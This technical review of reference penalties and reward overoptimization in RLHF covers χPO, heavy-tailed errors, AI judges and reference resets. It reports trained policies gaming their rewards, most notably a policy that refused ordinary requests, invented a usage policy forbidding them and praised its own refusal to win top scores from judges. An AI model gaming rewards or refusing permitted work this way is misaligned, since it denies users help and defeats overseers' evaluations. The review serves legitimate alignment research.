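χ² preference optimization (χPO) modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy directly to human choices between responses, without a separate reward model. DPO treats β · log(π/π_ref) as the reward in order to aim for the same optimum as training with a KL penalty. χPO uses β · (π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)) instead and clips extreme values.

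The theorem shows that, with a suitable β, the trained policy's true reward falls short of any other policy π*'s by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C = 1 + χ²(π* ‖ π_ref). If π* always gives one particular answer, C is 1 divided by that answer's probability under the reference. Getting the same bound therefore takes about 300 times as much data when that probability is 0.1% as when it is 30%. The trained policy is nearly as good as any policy that the data covers well, and it cannot be much worse than the reference.

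The proof again uses Cauchy–Schwarz. If the learned reward has a typical error of ε on the reference's responses, its average error on another policy's responses is at most about √(1 + χ²) · ε. A penalty of β · χ² grows faster than this error, so beyond some distance it outweighs anything the policy could gain by exploiting the error. This leaves a loss of about ε²/β from exploitation and about β · C from staying close to the reference, so β must be chosen to balance the two. A KL penalty grows too slowly to cancel the error in the same way.

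The assumptions are fairly demanding. The comparisons must come from the reference policy, the network must be able to represent the optimal policy, and people's choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer a comparable guarantee for arbitrary preferences. The bound also grows exponentially with the range of the true reward. The best β depends on quantities that developers don't know, and the paper gives no way to choose it from data. A β set without knowing those quantities still gives a guarantee, though a weaker one.

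To test χPO, researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the model's summaries against a baseline, and the table gives the average win rate over three seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
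| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

Each method won about 56% of comparisons at its best setting, so χPO did not produce a clearly better model. However, its performance suffered much less under a bad setting. Comparing the two methods at the same β exaggerates this advantage somewhat, because a given β imposes a stronger limit in χPO. χPO also still declined with long training, losing 8 percentage points between two and four passes at β = 0.05.

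### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether a KL limit can contain the proxy's errors also depends on how large the rare ones get. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, other policies can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

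We can build one by choosing a high threshold t and raising the chance of a score above t to 10/t. This adds at least about 10 to the average proxy reward, whatever the threshold. The KL divergence is about (10/t) · log(1/p), where p is the original chance of such a score. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises. The table compares a heavy tail, where the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, with a light one, where it is e^(−t).

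| Threshold t | Responses above it after the change | KL, heavy tail | χ², heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 10,000 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100 million | 10 |

With the heavy tail, a gain of 10 requires almost no KL divergence if it comes from a few extremely overrated responses. With the light tail, the same construction requires about 10 nats at any threshold, and no other method could achieve the gain with less than 7.6. The χ² column moves in the opposite direction from KL. A limit on χ² therefore limits the proxy gain as long as the proxy's variance under the reference is finite, as in the correlation theorem.

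If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference earns almost the same true reward as the reference. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" to mean that the proxy reward grows without bound while the true reward does not improve. The policy need not be harmful, since it behaves like the reference nearly all the time. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may find others.

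If the proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the reference penalty provably raises the expected true reward without limit. The optimal policy weights each response's reference probability by exp(proxy/β), where β is the penalty's strength. This weight splits into exp(true/β) · exp(error/β). Because the error is independent of the true reward, the policy favors responses with high true reward as strongly as it would without the error.

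Independence is essential, even with light tails. In one counterexample, the judge is exact on very good and very bad answers and noisy on ordinary ones, though right on average at every level of quality. If the noise is large enough, nearly all the highest-scoring answers are ordinary ones whose scores were raised by noise.

#### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. Since random sampling rarely reaches extremes, they also searched adversarially for inputs that Starling scored highly. The best one was so improbable under the chat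 model that a policy producing it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02.

This is reassuring for the two models examined, but a sample of 16,000 is too small to reveal much about one-in-a-million responses, which training runs can reach. No reward over a finite set of texts is strictly heavy-tailed, so the practical question is whether the largest errors are big enough to matter. Scores confined to a range, such as 0 to 1, avoid this problem. Clipping an unbounded reward can create a different one. For example, an agent whose reward for trading profits is clipped has no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

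Light tails also don't explain why Gao and colleagues found overoptimization in reward models of the same general kind. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are not independent, because the features that fool a reward model also tend to make a response worse. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why training on imperfect reward models works as well as it does.

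### When the reference is only an imitation

Even a perfectly enforced limit on divergence is only as good as the reference policy. The reference is usually a language model trained to imitate human writing, and designers trust the people more than the imitation. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to the imitation without staying close to the people it imitates.

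Part of the problem is that KL does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose a careful doctor never invents a citation, and a model trained to imitate the doctor invents one in 0.5% of answers. KL(doctor‖model) is only about 0.005 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A policy identical to the model has zero KL from the model but infinite KL from the doctor, because it sometimes invents citations. Imitation training makes KL(doctor‖model) small, but safety depends on KL(policy‖doctor).

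#### Simple behavior in novel situations

Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves and gives shorter programs more weight. For any hypothesis that fits the data so far, another makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts reward-maximizing behavior. Both fit the data equally well because the event has never happened. The second program is longer only by the code needed to describe the event, the reward and a search for high-reward actions.

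If that takes 100 extra bits, the imitator has to give the switch a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A policy that makes the switch then has a total KL of at most 69 nats from the imitator over the rest of its existence. More training data barely helps, because it only rules out events that have already occurred, and Cohen and colleagues prove that simple events that have never happened remain available for an extremely long time.

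This works only if the behavior is simple, and the authors argue that maximizing reward is simple. A policy may need great skill to gain control of its own reward signal, but that behavior takes few words to describe.

#### The Mixtral experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. The trained policy played a teacher in a conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral served as both the student and the reference. The reward was the positivity of the student's replies, scored by a small sentiment classifier. The researchers first tried an ordinary per-token penalty, but it either prevented learning altogether or failed to restrain the policy once the policy found a rewarding strategy. They then built a limit into the network so that the policy's total KL from the reference could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

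The teacher learned to send empty messages, which tended to produce empty replies from the student that the classifier scored as neutral, or 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into the 256-token conversation. It used most of its budget in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained a few empty messages, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing to send them added almost no divergence from Mixtral.

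GPT-3.5 rated the unmodified model's teaching above the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat policy's in 85%. With the same total KL budget, longer conversations contained at least as large a share of empty messages as shorter ones, even though their KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total KL of a conversation instead of the KL per token.

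Ten nats roughly corresponds to a rate of one in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that real teachers respond to students with repeated silence even that often. The policy was therefore probably further from human behavior than from Mixtral, though they could not measure this because nobody can compute the probabilities that real teachers assign to their words. The result also has a simpler explanation, which is that 10 nats is a large budget, and a poor reward could lead to bad teaching within it even if the reference were a perfect imitation. The experiment also doesn't test whether maximizing reward is generally simple, because silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded here.

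#### A reference that asks for help

The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of models that remain plausible given the data and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three plausible models put the chance of an invented citation at 0%, 1% and 2%, the cautious imitator assigns 0%, so no policy with a finite KL divergence from it can invent one either. The probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability.

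If the set contains the true demonstrator, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A policy's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the demonstrator, so a budget that limits KL from the imitator also limits KL from the demonstrator. Requests for help become rarer over time.

Nobody has built such an imitator for a language model. The exact version is impossible to compute. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend an ensemble of ordinary models for settings where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all its members might miss the same possibility. They also accept that keeping an agent close to human behavior limits how far it can surpass human performance.

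### If the center moves

All of these results measure distance from a fixed policy, whereas the center of a per-step trust region moves with every update.

The correlation guarantee still applies to a single update if r is the correlation under the current sampling policy. When an exact update is small, the proxy gain is almost equal to √χ², so any positive correlation is enough to raise the true reward. But the correlation changes as the policy changes. In the three-response example, it falls from 0.81 at the reference to 0.06 after three steps and −0.31 after four. To keep the guarantee, developers would have to measure r again during training, for example with new human ratings.

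The χPO guarantee depends on which policy generated the compared responses. If developers switch to a new reference policy, the guarantee does not carry over unless they collect new comparisons of responses from that policy.

The heavy-tail result applies to each update. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the sampling policy, even a very small KL limit allows an arbitrarily large proxy gain in one update. With light tails, the limit bounds the gain from one update but not the total over many updates.

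The problem with imitation becomes worse when the reference moves with the policy. A small enough limit on total divergence from a fixed reference can rule out the switch to simple, high-reward behavior, but a per-step limit lets the policy make the same switch gradually. A cautious imitator could not serve as the moving reference either, because its guarantee depends on a demonstrator the designers trust, and here the demonstrator would be the sampling policy, whose behavior is in question.

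## Experiments with learned reward models and AI judges

A reference penalty is worth using only if it produces a better policy than stopping training earlier would. Gao and colleagues compared the two in 2022, and later studies follow their design. They used PPO to optimize policies with 1.2 billion parameters against proxy reward models of many sizes, then scored the results with the gold model. They used a reference penalty in only one set of runs. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy's average was zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1.

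### The gold reward curve

As training moved the policy away from its starting point, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the distance as d = √KL(π‖π_init), where π_init is the starting policy, and found that this formula fits the gold reward well:

R(d) = d · (α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the measurements, and this β is not the penalty coefficient. The gold reward peaks where the slope is zero, at d = exp(α/β − 1), and equals β · d there. The gain falls to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is always about 7.4 times as far from the start as the peak, measured in nats. With illustrative values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 0.90 after 20 nats and is back to zero at 148 nats. The formula fails very close to the start, where it gives an infinite slope.

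A single α fitted every proxy size, while β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. In the example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak in gold reward from a KL of 20 nats to 106 and raises it from 0.90 to 1.55, so a modest improvement in the proxy allows much more training. More comparison data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and extra passes over the same data did not help. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

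Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which has a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n. Its gold reward followed a slightly different curve, d · (α − βd). They chose that formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

PPO used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement. Without a penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO reached a higher peak. They therefore warn against using KL to compare how much different algorithms have optimized. Some changes to a policy, such as shifting from one synonym to another, add KL without affecting either reward, and a targeted change that adds little KL can alter behavior a great deal.

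### The penalty sweep and the puzzle

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, using several penalty coefficients. At any given KL, the penalized policies earned more proxy reward than the unpenalized one, but the researchers measured no difference in gold reward. The penalty made gold reward level off earlier in training, so its effect on quality resembled stopping the unpenalized run early at the same KL. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, the researchers left it out of their other experiments.

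The extra proxy reward is expected in theory, because the optimal policy under the penalty has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same KL divergence. The lack of any accompanying gain in quality is more surprising.

PPO's restraint on each step also slows the growth of KL from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues did not know why this indirect restraint appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. By less overoptimization they meant a smaller gap between proxy and gold reward, not a higher gold reward. Every run included PPO's restraint and only the explicit penalty varied, so the experiment shows that adding the penalty widened the gap but did not test whether a tighter per-step limit would narrow it.

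A penalty discourages changes that earn little proxy reward per nat, which leaves more of the KL for changes that earn a lot. If many of the most rewarding changes still available are exploits, this could explain why the proxy reward rises but quality does not. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they caution that their result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

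### A repeat with AI judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found much the same with AI judges. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores and used them as proxies to train three policies. Every policy trained with a judge that scored without reasoning first eventually exploited that judge. Most earned close to the maximum score from the proxy while their gold scores fell. Larger judges generally allowed a higher peak in gold score and delayed the fall, but did not prevent it.

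To test the reference penalty, they trained Llama-3.1-8B against the 14-billion-parameter judge with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Exploitation was similar at every setting. They write that policies reached high proxy rewards when β was larger than 0.01, but a larger penalty usually lowers the proxy reward, so they may have meant smaller. If so, the strongest penalties limited the proxy reward but did not prevent the decline in quality.

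Even β = 0.1 may have been too weak in this setup. Because GRPO measures rewards in standard deviations, a reward one standard deviation higher multiplies a response's odds at the penalized optimum by roughly e¹⁰, or 22,000. The sweep rules out a benefit from the settings it covered, but a much larger β might have kept the policy closer to its starting point while reducing useful learning.

#### When the policy fools the gold judge

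Liu, Yu and colleagues found that a policy trained with a judge that reasoned before scoring had learned to exploit the gold judge. Gold scores had kept rising throughout training, which made such judges seem to solve the problem, but the responses showed that the policy refused ordinary requests, invented a usage policy that prohibited them, and added a note praising its own refusal. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it answered that platform policy did not allow it to write essays. The gold judge gave this response the top score, and the strategy still worked after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against it.

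The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares responses with those of a baseline model. The strategy therefore also worked on a judge other than the training and gold judges. Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might not hold for policies capable of manipulating the proxy, though they did not expect this of the models they used. A stopping rule based on the gold score would not have ended this run, because that score was still rising. The penalty sweep used a judge without reasoning, so it did not test whether a penalty would have kept the policy from finding the strategy.

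### An entropy bonus instead of a reference

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many responses, and it needs no reference model. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, compared it with a reference penalty by training models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o-mini compared the results with human-written summaries. For a response y of |y| tokens, the two training rewards were

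reference penalty: r − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

entropy bonus: r − (β/|y|) · log π(y)

Dividing by the length keeps the policy from collecting a larger bonus simply by writing more.

With β = 0.05 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the reference penalty kept training stable at all three model sizes. At the same learning rate, every model with an entropy bonus overoptimized, whatever the coefficient. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest and largest models trained stably with the bonus, but the smallest did about as well without it. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its starting point with any of six coefficients, even at a twentieth of the original rate.

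Apart from its length adjustment, the entropy bonus is a KL penalty measured from a uniformly random policy, so the optimal policy makes nonsense as probable as a good summary if the reward model scores them equally. A reference penalty grows as the policy moves away from ordinary text and pulls it back. The entropy bonus can instead reward this drift, because it grows when the policy assigns lower probability to its own responses.

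Reversing the bonus to reward low entropy stabilized the smallest model at the higher learning rate with two of the six coefficients, but no coefficient worked for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Çağatan and Akgün used one random seed per configuration, so the poor results for the middle size may be partly due to chance. At that size, a KL that was harmless for the other two sizes went with severe overoptimization. Gao and colleagues had found almost the same safe KL for two policy sizes, but this result suggests that a KL budget does not always transfer from one model to another.

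SimPO, which fits a policy directly to a fixed set of human comparisons, also needs no reference. Çağatan and Akgün show that its objective follows from the entropy-bonus objective, with two practical additions. SimPO worked well for the smallest model at a low learning rate, probably because training on fixed responses gives the policy less opportunity to find new exploits. But at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, it overoptimized too. They could not reproduce the results reported for χ² regularization, which weakens the experimental case for χPO described earlier.

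### Sweeps in which the penalty helped

A moderate penalty gave the best results in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025). The researchers trained Llama3-8B using PPO at five penalty coefficients, and GPT-4 compared each resulting model with the same model trained with the researchers' own method. The table gives each PPO model's win rate in two sets of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win.

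| Penalty coefficient | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| 0.001 | 30.5% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 34.5% | 27.5% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 30.5% |
| 0.5 | 28.5% | 25.5% |

The best coefficient differed between the two sets, beating the weakest by 9 points in one and 6 in the other. Stopping the weakly penalized runs sooner might have narrowed the gap. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lowering β during the run also produced a notably higher gold reward than keeping it fixed.

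In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found less benefit from the reference penalty. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna against a learned reward model that favored long answers, then had GPT-4 compare its answers with the original model's. Because GPT-4 also favors long answers, they compared scores only between policies that wrote answers of similar length. A larger penalty coefficient β stopped answers from growing excessively, but it also lowered the GPT-4 score by keeping the policy close to the original. When they clipped extreme rewards, β made little difference.

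The clearest benefit of a reference penalty comes from image generation. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards. The first checked whether an image contained the right objects in the right places, the second whether it spelled a given text correctly, and the third was a learned model of human preferences. With the penalty, accuracy rose from 63% to 95% on the first task and from 59% to 92% on the second, while separate measures of image quality stayed about the same. Runs without the penalty reached the same reward sooner but produced worse images, so the researchers conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping in practice. With the preference reward, quality held up even without a penalty, but the images became much less varied.

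Much of the damage in the first two tasks was unrelated to what earned the reward. An image with five clocks gets the full counting reward whether it is sharp or blurred. The penalized optimum keeps such equally rewarded images in the same proportions as the reference model. Without the penalty, changes to the network's shared weights can make images blurrier without lowering the reward. In the experiments with AI judges, by contrast, the bad responses earned the highest rewards, so suppressing them meant giving up reward.

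He and colleagues are less positive about Flow-GRPO. They report that it exploits a text-recognition reward in ways that reduce image quality, and that an ordinary KL penalty lessens this exploitation but causes the slower learning described earlier.

### Changing the per-step limit

Some experiments address Gao and colleagues' puzzle more directly because they change the per-step limit and measure quality with something other than the training reward. In *ODIN*, a narrower PPO clipping range raised the GPT-4 score at a given answer length by about 2.5 points. The score is 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so on 300 prompts, 2.5 points is a net difference of seven or eight answers. That is small for a comparison between the best checkpoints of many runs. The trend also became unclear once the researchers clipped the rewards.

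They also varied how many responses the policy generated before each round of updates. With 32, the policy trained on each response only once, before its weights had changed, so clipping had no effect. With 256, most updates used responses from a slightly older version of the policy. The researchers expected this to reduce exploitation, since an older policy would be less likely to produce exploits, but it led to longer answers and lower scores near the original length.

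Çağatan and Akgün reduced the clipping range much further, from 0.2 to 0.0001, for the 2.8-billion-parameter model with the entropy bonus. The KL between successive policies still grew, which clipping alone cannot reverse, and the model still overoptimized. In their runs with a reference penalty, successive policies did stay close together, but this included runs with a weaker penalty that eventually overoptimized, so small steps were not enough to protect quality.

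The strongest result in favor of a per-step limit again concerns images. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that the gold score under Flow-GRPO fell continuously as the proxy score rose. After they repaired the clipping, the gold score stayed stable at a comparable proxy score. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), the repair divides each probability ratio by the average ratio and also rebalances the gradients. If ratios average 0.9, for example, an action's ratio must rise a third above that average to reach a clipping limit of 1.2. Dividing by the average restores the intended margin of 20%.

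None of these experiments isolates the effect of the per-step limit in the setting that Gao and colleagues studied. *GRPO-Guard* changes the gradients along with the clipping, Çağatan and Akgün's test includes an entropy bonus, and the effect in *ODIN* depends on whether the rewards are clipped. A direct test would use one language model and one reward model, vary only the clipping range, and compare gold rewards at equal proxy reward as well as equal KL.

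### Why the results differ

#### Peak and final scores

Whether a penalty appears to help can depend on which checkpoint researchers evaluate, as in the three-response example from the section on early stopping. The table gives the true reward in this example for exact updates that start at the reference and continue until the policy stops changing.

| Penalty coefficient β | Highest true reward during the run | Final true reward |
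|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.25 | 0.51 | −0.29 |
| No penalty | 0.51 | −1.00 |

The last three runs are equally good at their best checkpoints, so the penalty looks useless by that measure, but their final checkpoints range from the best policy to the worst. Gao and colleagues compared gold rewards along the whole run, which gives an unpenalized run credit for its peak. A developer who cannot see the gold reward may miss that peak, in which case a penalty that makes the policy settle near it is useful.

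#### Run length

If a run ends before its peak, any penalty appears only to hurt, because it slows learning and there is no decline to prevent. In a longer run, the penalty helps only if it is strong enough to stop the policy near the peak. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps with at least 1,024 responses per step, and exploitation appeared at every β they tried. Çağatan and Akgün trained for about one pass through their dataset in batches of 64, and β = 0.05 was enough. Both teams normalized rewards, so the coefficient alone is unlikely to explain the difference. However, they also used different models, tasks and proxies.

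#### The optimizer

Lowering the learning rate can have the same effect as stopping early. For idealized updates, training for the same number of steps at a tenth of the learning rate is equivalent to stopping a tenth of the way through. This may be why Çağatan and Akgün's smallest model stayed stable at the lower rate without an entropy bonus.

The algorithm that applies the penalty may also matter. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with KLQ, an algorithm designed around the KL penalty, at the same penalty coefficients. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, KLQ's final models had the higher win rate at every coefficient on both datasets. But each comparison used only 32 prompts, with the responses shown in both orders, so a single win rate has a standard error of roughly 6 to 9 percentage points. The consistency across coefficients is stronger evidence than any one result.

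#### The quality of the proxy

A better proxy can reduce the need for a penalty. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained without a penalty exploited an ordinary reward model, but not one that the researchers had fine-tuned to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. *ODIN* trains a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality, then discards the length output. At almost every answer length, this produced better policies than tuning PPO's settings with the original reward model. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends limiting how high the reward can go, because very large rewards can stop reflecting quality. Reward clipping removes some of the incentive to exploit, which could explain why β and PPO's clipping range had less effect in *ODIN* once the researchers clipped the rewards.

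Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to estimate the benefit of retraining the proxy on new comparisons during a run. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, using k proxies in turn raises the gold reward at distance d by β · d · log k, where β is one of the fitted constants. With the illustrative values from earlier, using four proxies would add 1.24 at 20 nats to the 0.90 gained with a single proxy. They did not test this prediction, and they expected it to fail if each stage became too short.

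A penalty helps much less when an exploit keeps earning a high reward. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), policies learned to find loopholes in systems of rules, and their rewards came from fixed scoring rubrics instead of a learned judge. Adding a KL penalty, an entropy bonus or periodic resets of the trained weights changed the training only marginally, and the policies kept finding loopholes that earned reward.

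Standard accuracy tests may not show how exploitable a proxy is. Liu, Yu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on a scale where 100 is perfect. A 14-billion-parameter judge that used rubrics but did not reason scored 89.7, and an 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned scored 89.3. Policies trained with the non-reasoning judge lost gold reward as they exploited it, while policies trained with the reasoning judge earned high gold scores, at least partly by fooling both that judge and the gold judge. A developer could not have predicted either outcome from the agreement scores alone, or known how strong a penalty each judge would need.

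## References that move during training

A penalty toward a fixed reference policy restricts good changes as well as bad ones, while a per-step limit lets the policy move arbitrarily far from its starting point given enough updates. Several designs fall between the two by penalizing divergence from a reference that follows the policy during training.

The simplest way to move the reference is the *reference reset*. Every R steps, the training program replaces the reference with the current policy and keeps the same penalty coefficient β. The reference never changes if R is longer than the run, and it is always the latest policy if R is 1.

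### The algebra of resets

If each round of training reaches its penalized optimum before the next reset, the policy after i rounds is the one that a single round with coefficient β/i would produce, as the section on fixed references explained:

π_i ∝ π_ref · exp( i·r/β )

Five rounds at β = 0.3 therefore end at the same policy as one round at β = 0.06. The objectives match too. Putting π_{i−1} into the objective for round i gives

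E[r] − β · KL(π‖π_{i−1}) = i · ( E[r] − (β/i) · KL(π‖π_ref) ) + constant

so the two methods rank all policies in the same order, including imperfect ones. In exact form, resets only weaken the penalty.

Moving references also make it necessary again to choose when to stop training. In the three-response example from the section on early stopping, each round at β = 2 has the same effect as one exact update, so the true reward peaks after three rounds.

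Short rounds weaken the penalty further because it takes time to build up. Right after a reset, the policy and the reference are identical, so the penalty and its gradient are zero. The next table shows the results of applying the exact update for a combined reference and per-step penalty for 1,000 steps, with a step size η of 0.01/β.

| Steps between resets | Fixed coefficient that gives the same policy |
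|---|---|
| No resets | β |
| 500 | β/2.0 |
| 100 | β/6.3 |
| 10 | β/9.6 |
| 1 | β/10, the same as training with no reference penalty |

These formulas leave out side effects of real training. In the earlier coding example, the original ratio was four honest solutions to one trick. If sampling noise or shared weights move the ratio to 2 to 1, a fixed reference penalty pulls it back toward 4 to 1. Resetting the reference at that point makes 2 to 1 the new target, and nothing in the objective then favors the original ratio.

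### The summarization experiment

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, tested whether resetting the reference does more than weaken the penalty. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled about 278,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries, and the researchers trained a proxy reward model on those labels. They then optimized summarization policies from two model families against the proxy, using a variant of GRPO and resetting the reference every 200 steps. The table shows the share of test posts for which the gold model preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one.

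| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with resets did better than the 2.8-billion-parameter one trained with a fixed reference. The researchers tuned β separately for each method. For the smaller model, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets, so each round with resets had a much stronger penalty.

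With a fixed reference, no constant β matched the result with resets. The declining β mentioned earlier beat a constant β in this experiment but also fell short of resets. That schedule kept the original reference and used β/i in round i, so its exact optimum in every round was the same as with resets.

The most informative comparison is between a run with resets at β = 0.3 and a run with a fixed reference at β = 0.06. By step 1,200 their proxy rewards were fairly similar, roughly as the algebra predicts, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets, so the reset run earned its proxy reward in a less exploitative way. Since the exact optima are the same, the difference must come from how real training approaches them.

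These results call for caution because the table has one figure per model, with no spread across random seeds, and the judge is a reward model that a policy could also exploit. Resets also need many more gradient steps. When the researchers varied the interval between resets, longer rounds generally gave more gold reward for the same KL from the starting policy, but they considered 400 steps per round too much compute.

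### Three explanations

#### Flatter optima

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the shape of the optimum at which each round ends. An optimum is *flat* if small changes to the network's weights barely lower the proxy reward, and *sharp* if they lower it a lot. Small weight changes lead to slightly different responses, so at a flat optimum, similar responses tend to have similar proxy scores. If the true reward also changes little between similar responses, a proxy that scores two of them very differently must be wrong about at least one. In another of their experiments, a policy raised its score from an AI judge by adding brackets and HTML tags that didn't change the mathematics.

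They measured this in the smaller Pythia model. At the start of each round, the gradient jumped and the reward rose quickly. After the reward leveled off, the gradient shrank, and so did the sharpness, which they measured as the largest drop in reward over 32 random changes to the weights. The proxy also got better at predicting which of two responses from the current policy the gold model preferred. The next round then started from a policy whose responses the proxy ranked more accurately. This would explain why longer rounds helped, because the improvement came only after the reward stopped rising.

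These quantities moved together, but that does not show that flatness caused the accuracy. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions with random noise of a fixed size, which does not describe text. An exploit can also be flat. For example, if a judge gives a bonus to every answer with bullets, small changes to a bulleted answer do not remove the bonus. The researchers acknowledge that a flat but wrong optimum is possible, though they did not observe one. They also developed a direct penalty on the gradient, which the next section covers.

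#### A penalty that comes to dominate

Resets became popular in reasoning research for a different reason, which was to keep long training runs from stalling. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes ProRL, a method for very long runs of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. According to the survey, ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence from the fixed reference outweighs the reward in the objective. ProRL therefore periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimizer's memory of past gradients.

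NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) applied this recipe to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, using about 16,000 GPU hours and a β of only 0.0001. The developers reset the reference mainly when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving, rather than on a schedule. Training consisted of eight successive runs, and accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points on mathematics and 13.9 on coding.

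The second run is the clearest evidence for resets. The first run had ended with unstable training and falling validation scores. After a reset, with the same settings, the scores started to improve again. The developers also cleared the optimizer's memory, so the new reference may not explain all of the improvement. Later resets are harder to interpret because the developers also added new data, doubled the number of responses per prompt or lengthened the context. In the third run, the model began to repeat its answers without ending them, and the developers responded by changing the reward to penalize responses that did not terminate properly.

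The way the program estimates KL may partly explain how such a small coefficient could dominate. At β = 0.0001, a divergence of 100 nats lowers the reward by only 0.01 points. But the estimate contains the ratio π_ref/π, which is enormous if the policy samples a token that it has made very unlikely. If the policy gives a token a probability of one in a million and the reference gives it one in ten, the ratio is 100,000 and the penalty on that token is about 10. A reset brings all such ratios back to 1.

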